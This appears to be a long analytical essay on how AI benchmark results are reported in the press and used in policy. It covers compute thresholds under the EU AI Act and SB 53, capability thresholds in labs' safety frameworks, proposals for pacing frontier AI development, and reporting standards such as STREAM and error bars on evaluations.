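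*AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026), a story in The Week, takes the success rates with a persona, 73% for GPT-4.5 and 56% for LLaMa, from the university's press release. Rao's summary of the results omits the scores without a persona and the difference between students and other interrogators, so readers learn little about the protocol or the reference group. The story also repeats a line from The Independent that the test determines whether a machine can "show the same intelligence as a human being". Jones and Bergen think the test measures humanlikeness more than intelligence, so the story presents a narrow skill as a general one.

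In *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans*, published on the technology site BGR, Bradley (2026) explains that the chats were short, that the best results needed a persona, and that the findings have limited relevance to the real world. The headline omits these caveats. It is true of GPT-4.5 with its persona, but GPT-4o lost 79% of its games. The page's metadata lists a separate "headline approver", so Bradley may not have had the final say on the headline.

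Headlines also omit the test conditions behind company results. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model turned bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with about 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test used a mock-up of Firefox without some of its defences, and nearly all the successes relied on two bugs that have since been fixed. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%. Quoting only the 72% figure makes the model seem much more dangerous than Anthropic's tests showed.

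### Where exaggeration starts

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, measured how much exaggeration enters at each step. They collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the papers behind them, and 668 news stories. They then looked for releases and stories that claimed more than the paper did.

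The researchers coded three kinds of claim: advice to readers, causes inferred from correlations, and conclusions about people drawn from animals or cells. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, where "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" ranks below "drinking wine can increase cancer risk", which ranks below "drinking wine increases cancer risk". A second coder repeated roughly a quarter of the work, and the two coders agreed 91% of the time.

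| Kind of claim | Releases that went beyond the paper | Exaggerated stories, if the release was exaggerated | Exaggerated stories, if it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| People from animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These rates and the number of stories in each group imply that about 71% to 86% of the exaggerated stories, depending on the kind of claim, followed a release that was already exaggerated, while journalists introduced the exaggeration in the rest.

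The study was observational, so something in a paper could have led press officers and journalists to the same overstatement independently, though Sumner and colleagues cite other evidence that releases are the main source of science news. They assign most of the responsibility to the scientists, who help write the releases and approve them. The doctor and writer Ben Goldacre, quoted in Science Media Centre's *Bad media releases to blame for media's exaggerated reporting of health findings*, wanted journals to treat the press release as part of the publication and print criticism of it.

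The study is also known for finding little evidence that exaggeration increases news coverage. Newspapers covered 59% of the releases with exaggerated advice and 52% of those without. The gap was also about seven points for the other two kinds of claim, and none of the three gaps was statistically significant. But a lack of significance is weak evidence of equality, as with Microsoft's translation claim. The upper ends of the confidence intervals are gains in coverage of 21 to 27 points, depending on the kind of claim, so exaggeration could still increase coverage.

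These percentages can't be applied directly to AI news. A lab usually writes both the technical account and the announcement, often on one page, so there may be no separate paper to use as a baseline. A coder could compare the announcement's main claim with its own footnotes and appendices. That method would catch OpenAI's 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, because a footnote disclosed that the model was run on a different harness from its rivals, but not the "top 10%" on the bar exam, for which OpenAI gave no source. The general pattern probably applies to AI news too, because reporters who cover AI also work from announcements under time pressure.

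Sumner and colleagues measured what stories claimed, not what readers believed, so their study can't show how people understand "passed", "24%" or "human-level". They also doubt that accurate information is enough for people to make good decisions. Published mistakes give some idea of which labels cause trouble, and one 2026 benchmark led to several such mistakes.

### "Far from human level"

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) turns projects that professionals had already completed into tasks that a program can usually grade, such as laying out a circuit board or extracting the accounts from a company's annual report. An AI agent gets up to five hours per task. Each system receives a pass rate, which is the share of tasks with full credit, and a score, which is the average mark including partial credit.

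On 19 July 2026, The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* reported that AI models "score below 25% on job tasks". This was based on GPT-5.5's pass rate of 24.0%. GPT-5.5's average score was about 42 out of 100, weighting its results at the benchmark's three difficulty levels (64.7, 36.0 and 11.2) by number of tasks. The benchmark does not use a 25% threshold, which is just a round number above the best result.

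The researchers applied the words "far from human level" to the hardest tasks, which make up 38 of the 152 public tasks. GPT-5.5, run in OpenAI's Codex harness, completed none of them in full. The paper's main results include no score for people, so "human level" could only mean the level of the experts who supplied the projects, some of which took them days or weeks. Those experts succeeded by definition, because the benchmark consists of work they had finished. Another expert given five hours and the same grading program might do much worse.

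*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can build AI agents and includes a human baseline, which it notes is rare in this kind of benchmark. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours and permission to use an AI coding assistant, so the baseline does not measure what people can do without AI. The AI agent scored below the better of the two people on most tasks, but neither side was consistently ahead.

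The College Fix's figure was also out of date. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 ten days earlier, and Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of the centre that leads the benchmark, had already reported a 30.6% pass rate for it. The newsletter itself had trouble keeping up, since further down the page it gave the best result as 25.2%. On 24 July, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* still used the old result. By late November the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* had a new leader:

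| System | Tasks | Pass rate | Average score | Average score on tasks it did not pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (June) | 152 | 24.0% | about 42 | about 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 152 | 30.6% | 53.6 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (November list) | 122 | 30.3% | 48.4 | 26 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November list) | 122 | 45.9% | 77.4 | 58 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Each passed task counts as 100 in the average, so the tasks Gemini 4 Carbon didn't pass average (77.4 − 45.9) / (1 − 0.459), or 58. The makers revised the set of tasks between the summer and November, so the two halves of the table aren't strictly comparable. But GPT-5.6 Sol passed almost the same share of both versions, so the best pass rate seems to have nearly doubled in about five months.

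Gemini 4 Carbon's results would support either "AI fails most professional tasks" or "AI scores 77% on professional tasks" as a headline. The first is more useful to an employer who can't check the agent's output, since a circuit board that gets 58% of the marks may not work at all. The 77% score is more useful to a professional who can finish what the agent started, although it depends on how each grading rule awards partial credit.

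Even people who report on benchmarks misdescribe pass rates or confuse them with average scores. Berkeley's student newspaper, quoted in UCLA Faculty Association's *No Grade Inflation at Berkeley for AI* (2026), said pass rates count the runs in which an agent "gets a perfect score across all tasks". If that were true, GPT-5.5 would have completed the whole exam perfectly about one time in four. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, shows a rise of 32.6 points between 23 October and 18 November. That is exactly the difference between a 43.2% pass rate for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot and a 75.8% average score for one from Google. Snorkel AI's list gives Moonshot's model an average score of 74.4%, so the rise in average score is 1.4 points.

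### Failing an exam that has no pass mark

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that appeared in early 2025, has no pass mark, but headlines have described AI as failing it. The University of Sydney published *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, and a Neuroscience News headline called the exam "The Super-Benchmark AI Is Currently Failing". The exam's makers rejected questions that leading models of the time could already answer, so early scores were low by design.

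The makers had world-class experts in mind as the reference group. Dan Hendrycks, who led the project, told the New York Times that the idea came from a conversation with Elon Musk about MMLU, an earlier test that Hendrycks had also created. According to Fortune (2025), Musk thought MMLU's questions were "undergrad level" and wanted "things that a world-class expert could do". No single person meets that standard in every subject, from mathematics to ancient languages, and almost everyone would fail by it, so a low score can't show that a system falls short of ordinary human ability.

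The University of Sydney article quotes the makers' warning that high accuracy would not by itself suggest "autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". Writers who use this warning to play down a high score should be just as careful about drawing conclusions from a low one.

The story also circulated for months. In February, Texas A&M University (2026) published a press release in which one of the exam's contributors said that strong results on human benchmarks make it "tempting to think they're approaching human-level understanding". Neuroscience News reprinted the quotation. In June, the summary line of *AI has passed the test but not the exam* (Sandle, 2026) made the same point in very similar words. Readers in June could not tell from a phrase like "currently failing" which models had been tested, or when.

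A verdict can also understate a result without using the word "fail". Fortune (2026) reported on an MIT study that tested 41 language models on more than 11,000 job tasks. Fortune compared the typical model to "a disenchanted intern" who meets minimum standards but needs help to produce good work, and expected this to reassure workers. Passing the bar exam also means meeting a minimum standard, yet reporters treated GPT-4's pass as a triumph. The two results come from different tests and aren't equivalent, but the choice between "passed" and "barely adequate" depended on the writer as much as on the evidence.

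### Whether people have over- or underestimated AI

Readers who discounted all AI capability claims because many were inflated might have underestimated recent progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

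Todd, who was more optimistic than most, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but by Todd's account AI solved one in September 2026.

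Todd attributes part of his own error to how he read low scores. Benchmark scores tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A reader who sees a system score 4% on a new exam is likely to think it has barely started, when it may be a few doublings from the top, and "AI fails" headlines encourage this mistake.

Other scorecards are much less favorable to the optimists. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the pace predicted in their own 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%. Giving every prediction equal weight, which they consider a worse method, raised the original 65% to 75% (or 84% for the median). AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted only one hit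 among five settled predictions. The misses included forecasts that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The ledger covers "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be the boldest, and it treats each deadline as a threshold, so a prediction that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never does. Todd found that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. He calls the leaders slightly too optimistic, but the ledger would record most of those predictions as misses.

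Todd's evidence is also limited, because he graded himself on only a handful of formal forecasts and his examples rely heavily on benchmark scores. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Since early 2025, then, people have mostly underestimated what AI systems can do in tests, and discounting every claim would have made their judgement worse. The boldest predictions of how soon AI would transform ordinary work came too early. This record covers forecasters rather than headline writers, so it can't show whether the press as a whole has overestimated or underestimated AI.

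### What each writer gains

Labs have the clearest motive to feature favourable results, because a launch post also advertises to customers and investors. They still publish a lot that weakens their own claims, such as the 4.4% for Firefox and the appendix that separated GPT-5.2's wins from its ties. But they tend to put the favourable number at the top of the page and the less favourable one further down.

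Benchmark makers need their tests to look difficult and important. Yiyou Sun, a lead author of Agents' Last Exam, told FrontierNews.ai, in remarks quoted by PYMNTS, that the team built it to check predictions that AI would surpass people in almost all jobs by 2026 or 2027. Berkeley's newsletter cited the low pass rate to promote the benchmark as harder than its rivals, and the same issue invited new contributors to become co-authors. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), Sun later says it should have been called the "First Exam", since it was a first genuine attempt to test real professional work. He also describes how labs train on the skills that a popular benchmark measures and then announce record results. A low score therefore helps benchmark makers by making the test look hard, and helps labs by leaving the next model plenty of room to improve. OpenAI featured the benchmark in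 its launch of GPT-5.6.

Critics gain attention by disputing hype, and being wrong does them little harm. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid AI progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd lists Schmidt among the few who got it right.

Journalists have little time and a lot of competition. BGR's metadata lists Newzdash, a tool that shows publishers what is popular in search results, as the source of the idea for its Turing test story. But journalists can also reasonably defend simplifying results. Most people won't read about harnesses and confidence intervals, and someone deciding whether to retrain or buy a product needs to know roughly what AI can do. A story that lists every condition and reaches no conclusion leaves readers to guess, and they may guess worse than the reporter. Many stories, including Bradley's,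 give the conditions further down.

That defence justifies a short verdict, but some short verdicts are more informative than others. "Best AI Agent Fully Completes 1 in 4 Expert Job Tasks" is one word longer than PYMNTS's headline, and it makes clear that the figure is for the strongest system and that partly finished work didn't count. It leaves out the five-hour limit, which fits easily in the first paragraph.

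## Thresholds in law and in labs' safety frameworks

Governments and AI companies also set thresholds, but crossing one of these brings a developer obligations rather than publicity. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation that triggers legal duties. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards under a lab's own safety framework. Regulators can measure computation fairly easily, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. They are actually worried about dangerous ability, which is much harder to measure.

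### Where the compute thresholds came from

Compute thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate this number by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of that time the chips are busy. For example, if 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, run for 100 days and are busy 35% of the time, the total is 10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × (8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds) × 0.35, or about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That is above the threshold in European Union law and below the one in American rules.

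Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. It can change the threshold through secondary legislation, which the European Parliament or the member states can block.

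The American figure, 10<sup>26</sup>, comes from an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more computation than that. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical criteria, and 10<sup>26</sup> applied only until those were in place. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators had already adopted the interim number in SB 1047, a safety bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, partly because he thought a focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which also uses 10<sup>26</sup>.

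Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it releases a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including its own capability thresholds. Only the legislature can change the 10<sup>26</sup> figure, though a state department must review the definition every year from 2027.

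No experiment showed that models become dangerous at either threshold. The drafters had the models of 2023 in mind. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the EU's threshold covered the strongest model of the day, while the American threshold was a little above it and would cover only later models. This gives a reason to set thresholds in roughly that range, but the exact figures are just round powers of ten.

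### Capable models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, according to the forum user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. SB 53 counts that computation too, so these models seem to fall outside its definition of a frontier model.

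The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026) says that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. He said that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs alone would miss some capable models, and that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic called 10<sup>26</sup> a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers.

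Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train one year would take 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> the next and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> the year after. A tenfold cut in the threshold would therefore offset about two years of progress.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a lower threshold would hurt smaller companies. Anthropic's draft federal bill used 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks predicting that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he says this threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10<sup>27</sup> operations associated with leading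 models. A few days later, Kaplan disclosed that some leading Claude models were within a factor of ten of 10<sup>25</sup>, which weakened that comparison. But Sacks is probably right that more companies would cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. A revenue test like SB 53's would exempt most start-ups. McCandlish also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

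The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. As backslashN points out, a country could evade such an agreement if dangerous models need so little computation that they can be trained on an unmonitored cluster. Someone replying to that post cautions that "most" does not rule out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, used more than 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers usually keep these totals secret, so outsiders have had to estimate them, and Anthropic believes the estimates of its own totals were too high.

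### From a capability threshold to a number

Safety frameworks define their thresholds by describing abilities in words. Anthropic's lower threshold for biology and chemistry concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and its higher one concerns novel weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework makes much the same distinction between its "High" and "Critical" levels. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had one biology threshold, for a model that gives attackers with low or medium resources enough help to increase expected harm on a severe scale. The frameworks use words like "significantly" and "severe", which don't tell an evaluator which test result should count as reaching a threshold.

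Labs usually start with tests that are easy to run, such as questions about laboratory work. A model that fails them probably can't help a novice make a weapon, but passing doesn't show that it can, because making a weapon is harder than answering questions. Labs then test the model with people. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how evaluators ask novices to simulate the core steps of an attack with and without a model, then measure how much the model raises their success rate.

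Anthropic ran a trial of this kind on Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, in which participants wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, where the lab reports its tests, participants with only internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and thought one of 5 or more would add significant risk.

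The result was on the acceptable side, but each group had only about ten people, and each average had a margin of error of about 13 points. The ratio would be 4.2 if the unaided group's true average were 15%, and 1.8 if it were 35%. The verdict therefore depended as much on how well a few people did without the model as on the model.

Anthropic hadn't concluded that the model had crossed the threshold, but it applied its stricter safeguards anyway because it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI used similar reasoning for its ChatGPT agent two months later. Like a non-inferiority trial, this approach puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a small or noisy study leads to more caution. DeepMind builds in a margin differently, with an "alert threshold" that a model should reach before the real one.

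The company that wants to sell the model makes the decision. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation to the leadership.

### When the tests stop discriminating

Models eventually pass the cheap tests, and then a lab can no longer use them to rule anything out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe how much a test question reveals about the leading models as

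*d* = φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*)

where θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the leading models, and *z*, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or models have already been exposed to the question. The function φ is largest when its input is zero, so a question is most informative when its difficulty matches the models' ability. If every model can answer it, or none can, it separates nobody.

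Tests saturate quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20% to saturation in 15 months on a test of reproducing research results. Esposito and Zhang argue that replacement tests get more expensive as models improve, because only a few experts can write questions that are hard enough. Their formula is a simplified model, not an estimate from data, but the shortage of experts is especially plausible for weapons biology, where few people know the subject and many of them can't discuss it.

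Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as reaching the lower threshold, for non-novel weapons. Anthropic had already applied the matching safeguards to Claude Opus 4 sixteen months earlier. "Treated as reaching" is a weaker claim than "reached" because it describes the safeguards Anthropic chose, not what anyone has shown the model can do.

The higher threshold is harder to assess. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its most capable model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it. A trial with novices can't show whether a model would help skilled people design something new, and nobody has a set of successful attempts to use as a baseline. Evaluators have to combine indirect evidence, such as the model's performance on parts of the work and the opinions of specialists who have questioned it, and someone has to judge whether that evidence shows the model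 has crossed the threshold.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's verdict but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. All-or-nothing tasks can produce such jumps, so a correct verdict that the current model is safely below the threshold could still give little warning about the next one.

Even when outside evaluators check a lab's judgement, readers may be unable to check the evaluators' own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It reported that help from AI had nearly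 doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models were improving, but the public cannot check much of the basis for that figure.

### How officials have used capability claims

Some officials have cited exam passes and other capability claims directly. In his 2023 year-end report on the federal courts, Chief Justice John Roberts mentioned that AI could apparently earn Bs on law school assignments and pass the bar exam. He didn't repeat the claim about the 90th percentile. He predicted that AI would significantly affect judges' work, especially in trial courts, but that human judges would be around for a while, and he urged caution in using it. None of this depended on GPT-4's exact score or on whether it had beaten 90% or 62% of candidates.

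The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, drew on the labs' own capability thresholds. It quoted OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and concluded that the state needed more transparency and independent checking. SB 53 built on the report. A different test might have put the models somewhat further from the threshold. That would hardly have weakened the case for disclosure, but it would have weakened a case for banning models at the threshold much more.

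The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a panel of experts wrote for governments, stated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That matches a time horizon measured at an 80% success threshold. At 50%, GPT-5's time horizon was more than two hours, so the experts chose the more cautious figure and signalled this with the word "reliably". They made no policy recommendations, but a minister who read only the half-hour figure might conclude that there was more time to act than one who read only the two-hour figure.

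In these examples, officials used capability claims as reasons to pay attention to AI. Benchmark results can have more direct legal consequences in Europe, because the Commission may consider them when deciding whether to designate a model trained with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a model with systemic risk. A developer facing designation would have good reason to dispute the choice of benchmark, the harness and the human baseline.

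### Fixed lines and judged standards

A fixed compute threshold is predictable. A developer can work out before training whether its model will exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a small company can be confident that the law doesn't apply to it. An auditor can check the total against records of chips and running time without understanding what the model can do. A company with good lawyers and a popular product may persuade an official that its model isn't dangerous, but it can't persuade them that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations was under the threshold.

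A fixed line treats nearly identical models differently, and a developer can stop just short of it. It also goes out of date, as Anthropic's disclosure showed. A judged standard, under which an official or court decides whether a risk is acceptable, can account for new evidence and for safeguards, which compute thresholds ignore. But it is slower and less predictable, and its quality depends on who judges. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was leading the commercial race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it.

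A numerical threshold in a law doesn't always let officials check whether a model crosses it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the company's leaked draft bill, which would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses similar figures to define catastrophic risk. Officials can count casualties after a disaster, but before one they would have to forecast them, and a developer could dispute every step of the forecast. Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nine days later, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky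 AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company wanted California to be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, a standard that leaves far more to a judge.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment, but that a government should make them rather than companies weighing the risks of their own products. Lifland also doubts that blocking models at capability thresholds is the best way to slow development. He would rather cap the share of computing power that labs spend on making models more capable. Such a cap would be easier to check than a judgement about risk, though labs could argue about which research counts toward it.

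Legislators can combine a fixed threshold with case-by-case judgment. Road law has both a speed limit and an offence of careless driving, so a driver can keep to the limit and still be liable. The EU's rebuttable presumption also combines the two, since a fixed number determines who has to make a case and the Commission judges it. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every safety regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees but adds that liability isn't enough on its own. With liability as a backstop, it matters less if a model falls just below a compute threshold, at least for harms that a court can trace to the developer and that the developer could afford to pay for.

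### Defining a "much stronger" model

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined federal legislation to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human involvement. He argued that self-improvement is a spectrum that people wrongly treat as a yes-or-no matter, since companies have used models for small parts of the work for years. To draw a line on that spectrum, he suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait.

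Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links this to investors' pressure to release competitive models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer almost too inadequate for words and quotes its wording, which covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". If that means the industry's frontier, a lab could train a model far stronger than its own last one and use it immediately, as long as a competitor already had a better one.

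The number of days is easy to check, but deciding which models have to wait is harder. One possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If the law defined "much stronger" as five points higher, measurement error alone could put a model on either side of the line. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, for example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is almost seven points wide. Five points is also about the average gap between Anthropic's best internal model and its best public one from late February to late September 2026, according to Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*. Brinton used Anthropic's own version of the index, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

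The comparison model matters as much as the size of the gap. Suppose a law imposes a wait on any model at least five points stronger than the comparison model. A lab's last model to complete a wait scored 170, and the lab then trains models that score 172, 174 and 176. If the law compares each model with the one before, none has to wait. If it compares them with the last model that completed a wait, the third is six points stronger and has to wait. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes the second comparison, along with a minimum ability below which the rule doesn't apply and a penalty for developers who wrongly claim that a model isn't covered. This would stop labs from avoiding the wait by taking small steps, but "substantially more capable" would still need a definition.

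OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss as a different measure for pacing. Pretraining loss is a model's text-prediction error after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as coding. A lab could therefore make a model much better at research without changing its pretraining loss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, adds that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the same numerical limit would mean something different at each company.

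Some proposals avoid measuring how strong a model is. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a lag, which would let labs use only models of at least a certain age for AI research, and contrasts it with a freeze at a fixed level of capability. An auditor can check a model's age from a dated record of its weights, the numbers that define it, but would need an agreed test to enforce a freeze. Brinton would let labs use only publicly released models for their research, which is also easy to check. Because neither rule defines "much stronger", both would delay trivial improvements along with large ones.

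Estimates of a waiting period's effect also depend on this definition. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because labs would keep using their best cleared model, which is only slightly behind. Lifland expects a 60-to-90-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent. Lifland also assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, so a law that covered only "significantly" stronger models would probably cause a shorter delay.

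## What evaluators and labs should report

Legislators who want to slow "much stronger" models and readers of launch posts both depend mostly on test results that the developers measured themselves. Several groups have proposed what a developer should publish alongside a score so that outsiders can interpret it. The most detailed proposal covers only tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

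### STREAM and the human baseline checklist

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 criteria for the reports that labs publish with new models. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, and the information has to be in the report itself. A lab gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

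For full credit on the standard's threshold criterion, a report must state which scores would suggest a dangerous ability and which would suggest its absence, explain why, and say whether the evaluators chose these ranges before or after the test. In the standard's invented example, evaluators decide in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science students, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score is only weak evidence that it has them, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping with real laboratory work. Reporting only "passed" or "failed" would leave out this difference in the strength of the evidence.

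If a lab compares its model with people, the report must state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the lab recruited them. It must also report their results with a measure of uncertainty, explain how the evaluators got them to perform, and describe any differences between their test and the model's. A lab without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. For the model's scores, STREAM asks for confidence intervals, the number of runs, and either results under other conditions, such as different tools, or a statement that the lab tested no others.

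Several of these items draw on the checklist that Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues published with their review of 115 studies. It also covers how to design and run a human baseline. Evaluators should calculate in advance how many participants they need, avoid recruiting in ways that skew the sample, and give people an interface they can use, since many tests were built for machines. If they shorten the test to save money, they should say so. Google's comparison of Gemini with "human experts" on MMLU would not have met the first recommendation, because its report gave no sample size for the experts.

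STREAM covers only reporting, so a lab can satisfy every criterion while describing a bad test, as McCaslin and colleagues point out. But readers could then see that the test was bad.

### Error bars

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes five recommendations for scores of any kind. Evaluators should report the standard error in brackets under each score, along with the number of questions, and adjust it when questions come in groups. They should also ask each question several times, compare models question by question, and calculate beforehand whether a test is large enough. The adjustment for groups can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and Miller, who works at Anthropic, found that the adjusted standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, three times the unadjusted 0.44.

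Comparing question by question usually makes the error smaller, because two systems tend to find the same questions hard. If *r* is the correlation between their results, the standard error of the gap is

√( SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2*r* SE<sub>A</sub> SE<sub>B</sub> )

GPT-5.4 beat the students on OSWorld by 2.6 points, and each score had a standard error of about 2.3. The standard error of the gap is 3.3 points if the two scores are uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 2.3, which is still almost as large as the gap. The gap would be statistically significant only if the correlation exceeded about 0.83.

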